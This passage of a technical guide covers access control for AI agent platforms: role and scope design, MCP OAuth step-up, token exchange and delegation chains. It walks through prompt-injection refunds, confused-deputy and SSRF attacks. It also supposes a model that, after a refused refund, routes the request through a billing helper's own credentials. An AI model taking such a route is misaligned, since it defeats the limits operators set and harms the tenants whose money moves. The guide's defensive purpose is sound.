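| LangGraph | The "create_run" handler decides | The thread's read handler decides | The thread's update handler decides |

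Each Solace trace scope covers one agent. A supervisor with the trace scope for the support agent can list every task that started with that agent, but can open a task only if she has trace scopes for all the agents that took part. This is sensible because a task's record may contain data from each of them. Solace users always have access to tasks they created, so presumably they can also stop them. Tenants should find out in advance how to stop tasks that other users started.

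On AgentOS, starting and cancelling a run require the same scope, so if isolation is off, any clerk who can start the support agent can also cancel a colleague's run. Reading a run requires a second scope, "agents:read", which a service account's default token lacks. A nightly program with such a token can start a run but can't poll for the result until an administrator adds that scope.

LangGraph's split is less obvious from the names, because LangChain's *ThreadsRead* covers reading runs as well as threads, and its *ThreadsUpdate* covers cancelling a run. If a developer writes a handler for creating runs but forgets one for thread updates, whichever general handler applies will control cancellation.

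LangChain's own example shows how easy it is to get these permissions wrong. One handler covers all thread actions and limits users to their own threads, while a global handler refuses everything else. LangChain's rule is that the most specific handler wins, so the thread handler should handle thread updates, but according to the guide's commentary, the global handler does. If the commentary is right, nobody can cancel a run, whereas the rule would let users cancel their own. The example's handler for creating runs also checks only ownership, not the "write" permission required to open a thread, so a user who loses "write" could still start runs in their old threads.

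A more specific handler replaces the general one rather than adding to it. If the general thread handler checks the tenant and a developer adds a "create_run" handler that doesn't, new runs skip the tenant check.

LangGraph, AgentOS and Solace are all open until someone configures them. According to LangChain's *auth* reference, LangGraph accepts a request if no specific handler matches and there is no global one. Agno says that AgentOS skips scope enforcement without JWT authentication, so the roles an administrator has assigned have no effect. Solace's allowlist requires one setting that selects role-based access and another that enables the trust manager, a component that is off by default. With only the first setting, the platform allows every caller without any warning. Solace suggests confirming that a user in the right group can perform an action and that a user outside it can't. Only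 the second check can detect an open system, because an open system also passes the first.

### How fine should scopes be?

The support platform could define one scope for each tool or one for a group of tools. Separate scopes are easy to manage for four tools, but administrators would probably stop reading a list of 200. Umbraco, a content management system, allows a mixture. In its example, an agent gets every tool in the group "content-read" plus one named tool from "media-write". Groups are convenient, but when someone adds a tool to a group, every agent with that group gets access to it.

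In Solace Agent Mesh, a role with the wildcard scope `tool:*:*` satisfies every tool scope requirement, including any added later. Solace's sample role for ordinary users contains this wildcard, and Solace tells administrators to remove it from any role whose users should need permission for individual tools.

People often choose wildcards because narrow scopes are hard to use. In Solace, the scope for an agent deployed through the web interface must contain a generated identifier, and a scope with the agent's display name matches nothing. Solace recommends "agent:\*:invoke" unless the administrator has the exact identifier. On AgentOS, the AG-UI route rejects scopes for a single agent and accepts only "agents:run" or "agents:\*:run", so a developer who needs that route has to let its users run every agent.

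Separate scopes for reading and writing are an easy improvement. Okta, an identity company, has a server that lets agents administer user accounts. Its *Scope-based tool loading* lists a read scope and a manage scope for most of the server's tools, so an agent that only answers questions about accounts never needs permission to change them. Read scopes can still expose sensitive data, though. On the support platform, "run:read" may expose customer records to someone who lacks "customers.read", because the result of a run can include them.

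### From roles to scopes

The authorization server usually converts roles into scopes when it issues the token. The four roles from the support platform might map as follows:

| Role | Scopes |
|---|---|
| Clerk | agent:run, run:read |
| Builder | agent:write |
| Model manager | model:deploy |
| Approver | approval:resolve |

A careful authorization server would then compute

scopes in the token = Q ∩ C ∩ (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ …)

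where Q is the set of scopes the client requests, C is the set this client may ever have, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the scopes of the user's roles. Dana is both a clerk and a builder, so her roles allow three scopes. If the ticket console requests only "agent:run" and "run:read", her token has only those, and an attacker who steals it cannot rewrite the agent. This gives her something close to the clerk-only session of Sandhu and colleagues, as long as the console asks for no more than it needs.

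Large customers rarely assign roles person by person. In Solace Agent Mesh, an administrator can map a group from the customer's identity provider, such as "/sam-developers", to a role. The group name in the mapping must match the provider's exactly, including the slash. Mapping groups saves work, but it also lets whoever manages the customer's groups control who can run and change agents.

AgentOS can also look up roles when each request arrives, and by default it then ignores the scopes in the JWT. The lookup lets a demotion take effect before the old token expires, but it makes the server depend on a database or role claim for every decision.

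### How one scope for runs grants refunds

Ben is a new clerk at tenant 7. His token contains "agent:run" and "run:read" but not "refunds.create", because his employer doesn't want him to pay refunds. If he calls the payment service directly, it refuses. But he can get the refund through the agent:

1. Ben starts a run with the request "refund 200 dollars to this customer".
2. The agent API finds "agent:run" in his token and allows the run.
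3. The model proposes a call to issue_refund.
4. The runtime attaches the agent's own token, which contains "refunds.create".
5. The payment service accepts the token and pays.

Each check gave the correct answer to the question it asked. None of them asked whether Ben may issue refunds, and the same route gives him search_customer and send_email. A user's actual reach is

own permissions ∪ T(a₁) ∪ T(a₂) ∪ …

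where a₁, a₂ and so on are the agents the user can run, and T(a) is everything agent a's tools can do. A wildcard over agents adds the tools of every agent on the platform. Workflows extend the chain, because Solace checks a caller's permission once, at the start of the workflow, and not again when its steps call other agents.

In Solace, permission to invoke an agent includes permission to use most built-in tools. The exceptions are mainly tools with effects outside the platform. Solace's guide to tools lists sending email as an exception with its own scope, but its scope reference does not list email among the exceptions. Custom tools, which would include issue_refund, can require their own scopes, but a custom tool that requires none is open to every authenticated user who reaches the agent.

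The blogger maledias, in *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, observes that agents behave like this by default and proposes deciding which tools a user may have before the agent starts. The runtime would read the user's scopes and leave out every tool they don't cover. For Ben and for Dana, whose employer now also lets her pay refunds, the result would be:

| Tool | Required scope | In Ben's run | In Dana's run |
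|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | tickets.read | Yes | Yes |
| search_customer | customers.read | Yes | Yes |
| issue_refund | refunds.create | No | Yes |
| send_email | email.send | Yes | Yes |

This requires the users' tokens to include the first, third and fourth of these scopes and "customers.read", alongside "agent:run". Ben's agent can still read the ticket, confirm the double charge and write to the customer, but someone else has to pay the refund.

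maledias argues that a check at the time of the call is no substitute for leaving the tool out, because the model would still know about the tool and might try to use it. Solace does both, checking a custom tool's scopes before the model sees the tool and again before the call. Both checks seem worthwhile. Leaving a tool out saves failed attempts and gives an injected instruction less to work with, while the later check can catch a permission that an administrator withdrew during a long run, provided that it doesn't rely on the old token.

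If a platform supports scopes only on whole agents, the tenant can get a similar result with two agents. One has read_ticket, search_customer and send_email, and every clerk may run it. The other also has issue_refund, and only a few people may run it. This is clumsy, but it works with AgentOS's per-agent scopes and needs no change to the tools.

Neither design limits the size of a refund, because "refunds.create" covers 5 dollars and 5,000 dollars alike. If Dana runs the agent on a ticket with an injected instruction, the attacker can use her scope too. At 3 a.m., no user's scopes narrow the agent's, so its own token is the only limit. The night agent should therefore have a separate client registration without "refunds.create" and leave refunds until morning for a clerk authorized to issue them.

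## Authorization at MCP tool servers

The support agent's runtime attaches a token to every tool call, but the tools may sit on several servers, some of them run by other companies. For each server, the runtime must find out where to get a token and which scopes to request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to find and call tools on separate servers, defines a common procedure for this. The current rules are in the July 28, 2026 version of MCP's *Authorization* specification.

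MCP authorization uses OAuth 2.1 with some additions. The agent's runtime is the OAuth client and the tool server is the resource server, while the authorization server may belong to the tool's operator or to someone else. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July version introduces no fundamentally new concepts. The difficulty is more that one agent may deal with many tool servers and authorization servers, often with no earlier relationship to them.

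### From a refused call to a token

Suppose Dana starts a run, and the runtime has never called the ticket server before. The messages go in this order:

1. The runtime calls read_ticket without a token.
2. The ticket server returns a 401 error. A header in the response can give the address of a metadata document and should name the scopes the runtime needs.
3. The runtime fetches that document, which lists at least one authorization server. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send logins and token requests.
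4. The runtime finds or creates a client ID that the authorization server will accept.
5. The runtime sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a PKCE challenge, the scopes and a "resource" parameter that names the ticket server.
6. Dana approves, and her browser returns with a code. The runtime exchanges the code and the PKCE verifier for an access token, naming the ticket server again.
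7. The runtime repeats the call with the token. The ticket server checks that it is the token's audience, along with the usual tests, and returns the ticket.

The header in the 401 response might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="(address of the document)",
                         scope="tickets.read"
```

If the header lacks the address, the runtime tries two standard locations, first one that matches the tool server's path and then one for the whole site, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026).

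Two checks protect the runtime from a malicious authorization server. The runtime must discard metadata unless it contains exactly the issuer name used to look it up. The runtime also records this name before it sends Dana to the authorization server, and compares it with any issuer named in the response that carries the code. Otherwise, an attacker who controls one authorization server could trick the runtime into handing over a code from a legitimate one (a mix-up attack). PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the runtime would send the attacker the verifier together with the code. The comparison only works if the legitimate server includes its name in the response, which the July version recommends but does not yet require.

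Discovery also creates a risk for a hosted platform, because the runtime fetches addresses that the tool server chose. If tenants can connect their own tool servers, a hostile tenant's server could answer the first call with an address inside the platform's network, such as the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The runtime can reach that service even though the tenant can't, and error messages might carry some of the response back to the tenant. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide recommends requiring HTTPS, blocking private address ranges and sending these requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations. A platform that connects only to its own four tool servers can avoid most of this risk by using a fixed list of addresses.

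Developers used to register an application manually with each authorization server and receive a client ID. This works for tool servers that the platform knows in advance, and the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) rules still give priority to an existing registration. If there is none, the client should use a client ID metadata document. Its client ID is then the web address of that document, which gives the client's name and return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that it lists the return address in the request.

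In the older alternative, dynamic registration, a client signs itself up by sending a request. The July version deprecates it, but the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page specifies at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so platforms will still encounter it for some time. A metadata document is better evidence of identity than self-registration, although it proves only that someone controls a web domain. For a desktop application that receives its code at "localhost", the document can't show which program on the machine is listening. A hosted runtime with a return address on its own domain does not have this weakness.

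### A token for one server only

Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0 (RFC 8707) defines the resource parameter. An authorization server that supports the standard binds the token to the server named in the parameter, usually through the audience claim. An MCP server must refuse any token not meant for it.

If tool servers accept tokens issued for other servers, any operator could do what the shift planner's operator tried with Dana's token, and an agent with 20 tool servers gives 20 operators the chance. For example, if tenant 7 connected a translation service that used the same authorization server as the payment tool, the translation company, or an attacker who broke into it, could pay refunds with any token it received that had the "refunds.create" scope.

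This protection works only if the client names the tool server, the authorization server binds the token to that server, and the tool server checks the binding. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding depends on support from the authorization server, which neither the client nor the tool server controls. Clients must send the parameter that names the server whether or not the authorization server supports it. If the authorization server ignores the parameter, a tool server that follows the rules will need some other proof that it is the intended recipient, or will have to turn legitimate users away. A developer in that position may well switch off the check, and the system will appear to work normally without it.

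A token's audience only distinguishes one server from another. If all 50 tenants use one payment server at one address, their tokens can have the same audience, so the server still has to check the tenant.

The July version of the Model Context Protocol removed protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls issues an identifier, such as the number of a half-completed refund, and receives it back as an ordinary argument. Someone who guesses the number could interfere with another user's refund. The protocol's guide therefore forbids servers from treating possession of such an identifier as proof of identity, and recommends storing it with the user ID from the verified token.

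A tool server must not pass tokens on, either. The payment tool probably calls a payment provider behind it, and the easiest code would forward Dana's token unchanged. The specification forbids this "token passthrough" and requires a separate token from the provider's own authorization server. The reasons are mostly about what the provider and the payment server could no longer rely on:

- The payment server may limit the number or type of requests. If its clients hold tokens that work directly at the provider, they can go around these limits.
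- The provider's log may show the request as coming from someone other than the payment server that forwarded it, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- A thief with a stolen token can use a server that forwards tokens unchecked as a relay for getting data out.
- A token that several services accept lets an attacker who compromises one of them move on to the rest.

A separate token fixes these problems, but it may identify only the payment server to the provider, not Dana. Delegation keeps her identity attached to the request.

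Separate tokens are not quite enough when the tool server uses a single client ID at the provider for everyone. The Model Context Protocol guide describes a confused deputy attack on such servers. Applied to the payment tool, it runs as follows:

1. Dana connects through the payment server and approves it on the provider's consent page. The provider sets a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
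2. An attacker uses dynamic registration to sign up a client with the payment server, giving a return address on the attacker's own site.
3. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. She clicks it. The provider sees the payment server's usual client ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
5. The payment server creates an authorization code for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's site.
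6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the payment tool as Dana.

The provider was dealing with the payment server, but it could not detect that a different client was behind the request. An audience check wouldn't help, because the attacker's token is for the payment server. The payment server must show a second consent page that names the client, the scopes and the return address before it contacts the provider. This would give Dana a chance to notice that she was about to authorize a client she didn't recognize.

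### Step-up authorization, from tickets to refunds

The runtime's first token should cover only what the first call needs. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token. This is step-up authorization. The refusal is a 403 response with the error "insufficient_scope":

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
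                         scope="refunds.create",
                         resource_metadata="(address of the document)"
```

The server should list in one response every scope the current call needs, so that the user doesn't go through several rounds of authorization for one action. It may also base the required scopes on the call's arguments. For example, a payment server could require an additional scope for large refunds.

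The client then computes the union of the scopes it has already requested and the ones in the response, asks the authorization server for that set and retries the call. If Rₙ is the set in the client's nth request and Cₙ is the set of scopes in the refusal that follows, then

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ Cₙ

Suppose all four support tools are on one MCP server, Dana's roles allow every scope involved, and she approves each request. Her session with a double charge goes like this:

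| Call | Scopes in the token | Server's response | Scopes the runtime requests next |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | No token | 401, names tickets.read | tickets.read |
| read_ticket | tickets.read | Returns the ticket | |
| search_customer | tickets.read | 403, names customers.read | tickets.read, customers.read |
| search_customer | tickets.read, customers.read | Returns the record | |
| issue_refund | tickets.read, customers.read | 403, names refunds.create | tickets.read, customers.read, refunds.create |
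| issue_refund | All three | Pays the refund | |
| read_ticket, for the next customer | All three | Returns the ticket | |

The risk is in the last row, where the runtime needs only "tickets.read" for the next customer's ticket but its token still allows refunds. If that ticket contains an injected instruction to refund 900 dollars, the server won't return a 403 and Dana won't see a consent page, because she already approved refunds for the previous customer.

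It follows from the formula that R₁ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ R₃ and so on. The flow consists of reading the error, computing the union, authorizing again and retrying, and none of these steps removes a scope. Taken literally, the rule even brings back scopes that Dana declined, because it counts what the client requested and not what it received. (Another passage in the specification speaks of scopes "previously granted", so developers could reasonably implement either.)

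The union rule enlarges only the set of scopes that the client requests. A careful authorization server still grants no more than the user's roles allow, so Ben can't use step-up to get "refunds.create", which none of his roles includes. The larger requests therefore affect people and agents that are entitled to a powerful scope but rarely need it.

### Why the client keeps its old scopes

The union rule solves a problem that Soormally describes in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. The problem arose in an attempt to use step-up at WunderGraph, a company whose software exposes business data to agents as MCP tools. One tool listed employees and required "employees:read", and another updated an employee's mood and required "employees:write". He tested them with the example client from MCP's official TypeScript SDK, which many developers build on.

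The client logged in with the read scope and listed the employees. When it tried to update a mood, the server returned a 403 naming the write scope. The client replaced the read scope with the write scope, so its next token allowed writing but not reading. The next request that needed to read failed, and the client swapped the scopes back. This cycle repeated endlessly, opening the browser for each new login.

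Under the specification at the time, servers were expected to prevent this by repeating the client's existing scopes in each 403. Soormally objected that the underlying OAuth standard for bearer tokens uses the scope field for what the requested resource needs. A server would also have to inspect each client's token to know which scopes to repeat. He proposed that servers list only the scopes the current call needs and that clients accumulate them, and the July 2026 version takes this approach.

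The union rule greatly reduces the number of consent pages a user sees. Suppose Dana handles 30 double charges a day, and each requires her to read a ticket, look up a customer and pay a refund, with a different scope for each call. If the runtime replaced its scope every time and the authorization server asked for her approval at each change, she would see 90 consent pages a day. With the union rule she sees three. She is unlikely to read all 90, so the stricter design might not be safer.

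But the cost to least privilege is also real. The Model Context Protocol guide warns about broad tokens, which attackers can obtain from logs or memory, and recommends a minimal first set with additions as needed. A long session under the union rule ends up with nearly the same broad token, only later. Two other recommendations make it arrive sooner or stay longer:

- The guide advises servers to include "related scopes that commonly work together" in a 403. If the support server considers lookups and refunds related, the first customer search already brings in "refunds.create".
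- Clients may request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without the user. Tabata considers these important for agents that keep working long after the user has left. They may also keep Dana's refund permission alive overnight.

The specification allows a better arrangement by letting clients handle a 403 "in other, appropriate ways". A runtime could keep its ticket token and request a second, short-lived token for the refund, then delete the second token after that one call. This would avoid Soormally's loop, which came from overwriting the only token. The second token would also need any scopes that the server requires for every call. WunderGraph's server, for example, requires one scope to connect and another to call any tool.

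A runtime could also drop its accumulated scopes at the end of each run. Users would again see more consent pages, unless an administrator has approved the scopes for all staff in advance, as is often the case on company platforms. With that approval, the extra logins happen without anyone noticing and getting a narrow token takes only a moment, so there seems to be little reason to carry refund permission from one ticket to the next.

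Pre-approval also removes a safeguard, because step-up limits a misled agent only if somebody decides whether to grant the new scope. When the runtime requests the scope automatically and the authorization server grants it automatically, an injected refund succeeds after two extra messages. Clients that act on their own behalf, such as the night agent, may either attempt step-up or stop at the 403, and the night agent should stop. Even if Dana reads the consent page, it shows her the scope but not the amount or the customer, so she can't tell a proper refund from an injected one.

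### What the specification leaves out

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server can offer its tools to anyone who connects and still comply with the protocol, so a customer can't tell from the label "MCP-compatible" whether a product controls access. Servers that support authorization over HTTP "should" follow the specification but are not required to. Hyrax (2026) reported that the November 2025 version had already made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for servers reached over HTTP, which is stronger than the wording of the July 2026 text.

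Many MCP servers run locally, as a process on the same machine as the client, and exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). The authorization specification does not cover these servers, which should take their credentials from the environment, typically as a key in a configuration setting. If the support platform ran its payment tool this way, there would be no 401 response, no scopes from the MCP flow and no audience check, so the key's own permissions would be the main limit on refunds. One advantage of stdio is that only the client that started the process can easily communicate with it.

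If the 401 response names no scopes, the client should request every scope in the "scopes_supported" list from the server's metadata, or omit the scope parameter if there is no such list. The Model Context Protocol guide justifies this fallback rule by explaining that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes of an unfamiliar server matter, so the user and the authorization server should decide. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, and the same guide counts publishing every scope there as a common mistake. The sample metadata in OpenAI's *Authentication* guide lists both "files:read" and "files:write", so a client that followed the fallback rule with such a server would request write access from the start.

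On the support platform, one forgotten line in a header could therefore give every ticket reader's token the refund scope from the first login, if the user's roles allow it. Clients can also request too many scopes by using the wrong list. An issue on GitLab's tracker cites a bug report that the MCP client in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requested every scope the authorization server supported instead of those for the tool server. An authorization server that also handles email and payroll may support many scopes.

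Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's review of the July changes, describes all of them as worthwhile but notes that they cover only how a client authenticates to a server. Operators must still handle agent identity, delegation, decisions on individual requests and audit. This seems accurate, since a system that implemented the specification perfectly would still pay the injected refund.

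### What clients and SDKs do

Step-up authorization needs support from both the client and the server, and in the first half of 2026 that support was inconsistent. The reports below describe particular versions of products that change every few weeks, so the tests are worth repeating before choosing a client.

*MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026) reported on February 23 that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gave users no way to approve a new scope when a server required one. The server returned a 403 error in the proper form, naming the scope "product_write". Cursor version 2.4.21 displayed the error, but the user had to log out completely and start again. A person who replied on the forum had trouble finding a server to test with, because all the ones they used granted the full permissions of the user's account.

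MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Cursor* lists several later fixes for problems with expired and outdated credentials, which are different from a missing scope. In May 2026, another user reported in *Cursor Cloud Agents bug in OAuth scope handling* that Cursor's cloud agents requested no scopes, even at the first login, although the desktop version worked with the same server.

Two threads on OpenAI's developer forum concern ChatGPT as a client. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, online by March 2026, a developer noticed that OpenAI's documentation told servers to put the request for more scopes inside the tool's result, while the MCP specification puts it in an HTTP 403 response. A server that implements only one method may fail with clients that expect the other. In *ChatGPT does not re-trigger OAuth on 401 + WWW-Authenticate*, online by April 2026, a developer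 found that after a token expired, ChatGPT told the user to log in again but did not open the login page.

These failures are inconvenient and encourage developers to use broad tokens. If a client can't add a scope during a session, the simplest way to keep users happy is to request every scope at the start.

SDK developers were working on step-up authorization over the same months. koic (2026) merged client-side support into the Ruby SDK on June 13. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026), a proposal still open in late May, would let developers attach scopes to each tool on servers built with the TypeScript SDK. The SDK would check the scopes before the tool starts, because the server has to send its HTTP status code before the tool runs. If a refund tool turned out to need another scope halfway through, the server could no longer return a 403.

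A reviewer found that the first version of this code accepted a token with only one scope when a tool required two. A refund tool that required both "customers.read" and "refunds.create" would have let every clerk who could look up a customer issue refunds. The revised version requires all the listed scopes unless the developer explicitly allows alternatives. Code that checks scopes needs a test with a token that has some but not all of the required scopes.

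The revised version also lists only the current call's scopes by default, which is the preferred approach in the July specification. Developers can switch back to repeating earlier scopes for clients that still overwrite the scopes they have. SamMorrowDrums expected GitHub's own MCP server to keep repeating them at least until Microsoft's editor VS Code could accumulate scopes.

The same discussion raised a possible point at which to shrink the set of scopes. When a token expires and the client has no refresh token, the server returns a 401 and the user logs in again. A proposed change to the Python SDK drops the accumulated scopes at that point. SamMorrowDrums found that the draft specification did not cover this case and asked for a rule to keep the SDKs consistent. The July text has no explicit rule for it either. Dropping the scopes seems right, since the client can always request the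 ones the agent still needs when the server next refuses a call.

Google Cloud (2026) announced support for the new version in Google's MCP servers on September 14, less than seven weeks after the version was published. This support makes the newer rules available, but it does not show how finely each server divides its scopes.

### How many servers use OAuth

According to a widely repeated figure, 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth. Hyrax attributes the figure to a survey by the company Astrix Security but cites it through Microsoft's App Service team. The figure is therefore third-hand, and it is given without the sample or method needed to interpret it.

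The figure depends heavily on which servers were counted. A count of published source code would include many stdio servers, which are not supposed to use MCP's OAuth flow, and experiments that nobody runs. A count of servers reachable over the internet would be a much better guide to how many are exposed. The other 91.5% are not necessarily open to anyone, because a server may require an API key. The figure also predates the July 2026 version, so it can't show whether the new rules have had any effect.

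Given the figure, it still seems unlikely that most tool servers check audiences and scopes, which fits with the Cursor forum user's failure to find a server to test with. The support platform can reasonably assume that an outside tool server has no useful scopes until a test shows otherwise. The test takes a few minutes and consists of three calls to the server, one without a token, one with a token for a different server, and one with a token that lacks the required scope. All three should fail.

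## Acting for a user: delegation and its limits

Ben got his refund because the payment service received only the agent's token, which contained nothing about him. The platform can change whom the token names. It can give the agent its own account, let the agent act as the user, or issue a token that names both.

### Service account, impersonation or delegation

With a service account, the agent uses a token in its own name, no matter who started the run. With impersonation, it uses a token that names only the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines impersonation to mean that, within the rights the token covers, a service receiving it can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the token names both the agent and the user whose authority it uses.

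Suppose the agent pays a refund in each of these ways during one of Dana's runs:

| | Service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment server sees | The agent | Dana | Dana, with the agent acting for her |
| Its log shows | The agent paid, but not who asked | Dana paid | The agent paid on Dana's behalf |
| Possible confused-deputy failure | Ben gets a refund that he may not issue | A ticket's author uses Dana's authority, and the log blames her | A ticket's author uses authority that Dana and the agent share |

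Impersonation is enough to stop Ben from creating refunds, because a token in his name would not include "refunds.create". But the payment server can't apply a stricter rule to the agent than to Dana, because their requests look the same. If an injected instruction makes the agent issue a 900-dollar refund, Dana will have trouble showing that she didn't do it herself. Delegation lets the server set separate limits for agents and lets an investigator see that an agent was involved, but it doesn't prevent the injected refund.

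A token in Dana's name may still contain a client ID, which identifies the software that requested the token but not necessarily the agent that acted. McGuinness distinguishes the registered client from the principal who authorizes the action and the actor who carries it out. If the support platform registers its runtime as a single client, all 50 agents share the same client ID.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

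OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, Jones et al.) lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose Dana asks the agent to refund a double charge on a platform where a single authorization server issues all the tokens.

1. Dana's console sends her request to the agent API with her access token. This will be the subject token, which identifies the person the agent is acting for.
2. The runtime gets a token in the name of tenant 7's agent through the client credentials flow. This will be the actor token.
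3. When the model proposes issue_refund, the runtime sends both tokens to the authorization server. It names the payment server as the audience and requests the scope "refunds.create".
4. The authorization server authenticates the runtime, validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana.
5. It returns a new access token, and the runtime attaches this token to the call.
6. The payment server checks the new token and pays the refund.

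The request in step 3 looks roughly like this:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(Dana's token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(the agent's token)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=payment-server
&scope=refunds.create
```

The new token might contain these claims:

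```json
{
  "iss": "support-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "payment-server",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "tenant": "tenant-07",
  "exp": 1791365460,
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent-07" }
}
```

The token's subject is still Dana, and the *act* (actor) claim identifies the agent. In one of the standard's examples, the token lasts one minute, which would be long enough for a single refund.

Dana's original token can include a related claim, *may_act*, which names a party allowed to act for her. If it names "support-agent-07", the authorization server can easily refuse an exchange by another tenant's agent.

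The actor token is optional, and without it the result can only be impersonation. If a developer leaves out the two lines of the request that supply it, every call still works, but the log no longer names the agent. Even when the runtime sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the agent. A developer can check by decoding a token and looking for *act* before relying on it.

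### What the standard leaves to policy

RFC 8693 mainly defines the format of the request and the response. Most decisions about authority are left to whoever runs the authorization server:

| Question | Answer in RFC 8693 |
|---|---|
| Must the server validate both tokens? | Yes |
| Must the program requesting the exchange authenticate? | The operator decides |
| Must the server check that the agent may act for this user? | The server can use *may_act*, but the operator sets the policy |
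| Must the new token allow less than the old one? | No |
| Does revoking the old token revoke the new one? | Not in general |

If the server doesn't authenticate the program, anyone who steals Dana's token can exchange it for tokens that other services accept. The audience check on the stolen token would then protect very little, because the thief could request a token with the right audience.

The fourth row matters even in a legitimate exchange. Dana's console token had only the scopes "agent:run" and "run:read", yet the new token has "refunds.create", so the server must have found that scope somewhere other than the old token. One option is to put all of Dana's tool scopes in her console token and only remove scopes during an exchange. This rule is easy to check, but it makes the console token more valuable to a thief. The alternative is to look up Dana's current roles at each exchange,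 much as AgentOS can at each request. The lookup seems worth the extra work for refunds.

A runtime should also request a token for one tool server at a time. If it names several services and several scopes in one request, it requests every scope at every service. Two services and two scopes make four combinations, and the agent may need only two.

### The intersection rule

Naming Dana and the agent in one token does not settle how to combine their permissions. The safest rule is that everyone involved must agree. Let U be the set of calls the user may make, A the set the agent may make, T the set the token permits and P the set the tenant's policy permits. The platform should allow a call c only if

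c ∈ U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P

Surapani and colleagues explain that an agent's authority needs to depend on both the user and the organization, because a user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

Ben may read tickets but not issue refunds, and the agent may do both. If the runtime uses token exchange, his request from earlier now goes differently. The authorization server issues a token for read_ticket, because both Ben and the agent have "tickets.read". When the runtime requests "refunds.create", the server finds that scope among the agent's permissions but not among Ben's, and refuses. The table adds some cases for Dana, including one in which her employer has temporarily stopped all refunds by agents:

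| Call | User | Agent | Token | Tenant's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: read_ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Ben: issue_refund | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Dana: issue_refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Dana: issue_refund, with a token for tickets only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Dana: issue_refund, while refunds by agents are suspended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

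OpenAI's requirement that a key and its owner's role must both allow a call is a smaller version of the same rule.

Under the intersection rule, an agent can do for Ben only what he could already do himself, so what he can access, directly or through the agent, shrinks to U, his own permissions.

The intersection rule does not stop an injected refund in Dana's run, because all four sets allow it. Surapani and colleagues explain what is missing by distinguishing a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where each piece of content came from. Dana does have the authority to make the refund, but the instruction to make it came from a customer's ticket, and the four sets don't record that. The rule is useful because it limits an attacker to the permissions Dana and the agent share, but those permissions still allow a lot of theft.

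### Sub-agents and shrinking authority

The support agent may start a helper to summarize a long ticket. The helper has no need for refunds or email, so it should get less authority than the support agent has. Let G₀ be Dana's permissions, Aₙ the permissions of the nth agent in the chain, and Hₙ what the previous principal hands over for the task. The authority at each hop is then

Gₙ = Gₙ₋₁ ∩ Aₙ ∩ Hₙ

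Each set is contained in the one before it, so authority can never grow from one to the next. For example, Dana and the support agent may both use all four tools, but the agent passes only "tickets.read" to the helper. The helper gets only that scope, even if its own permissions also include customer records.

To get the helper's token, the runtime does another exchange, with the support agent's delegated token as the subject token and the helper's own token as the actor token. The new token can record the whole chain by nesting one *act* claim inside another:

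```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "ticket-server",
  "scope": "tickets.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent-07" }
  }
}
```

The outermost *act* claim identifies the helper, which is making the current call, and the inner one identifies the support agent before it. Jones and colleagues forbid the ticket server to use earlier actors in its access decision, because they are listed only for information. The ticket server therefore can't correct a mistake at an earlier hop by checking whether an intermediate agent lacked a permission. The authorization server must do all narrowing of permissions when it issues each token.

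The chain breaks when a sub-agent uses a credential of its own. Suppose the platform also has a billing helper, whose service account includes "refunds.create". Ben can now get his refund after all:

1. Ben asks the support agent to refund 200 dollars. The authorization server refuses to issue a refund token, as it should.
2. The model, still trying to complete the task, passes the request to the billing helper.
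3. The billing helper gets a token with its own client credentials. Its subject is "billing-helper", and Ben's name is gone.
4. The payment server finds a valid token with the right scope, and pays.

This can happen without an attack, because a model that tries another route after a refusal may find the billing helper by itself. The platform could prevent it by giving the helper no service account for refunds, so that the helper has to exchange the token it receives from the support agent. The payment server could also refuse any refund token whose subject is an agent. This second safeguard is useful because one forgotten service account is enough to bypass the limits of the whole delegation chain.

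Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can also branch and merge. If one helper handles a batch of tickets for both Ben and Dana, it must use each person's token only for that person's tickets. If it combines their permissions or uses Dana's token for the whole batch, Ben benefits from her authority.

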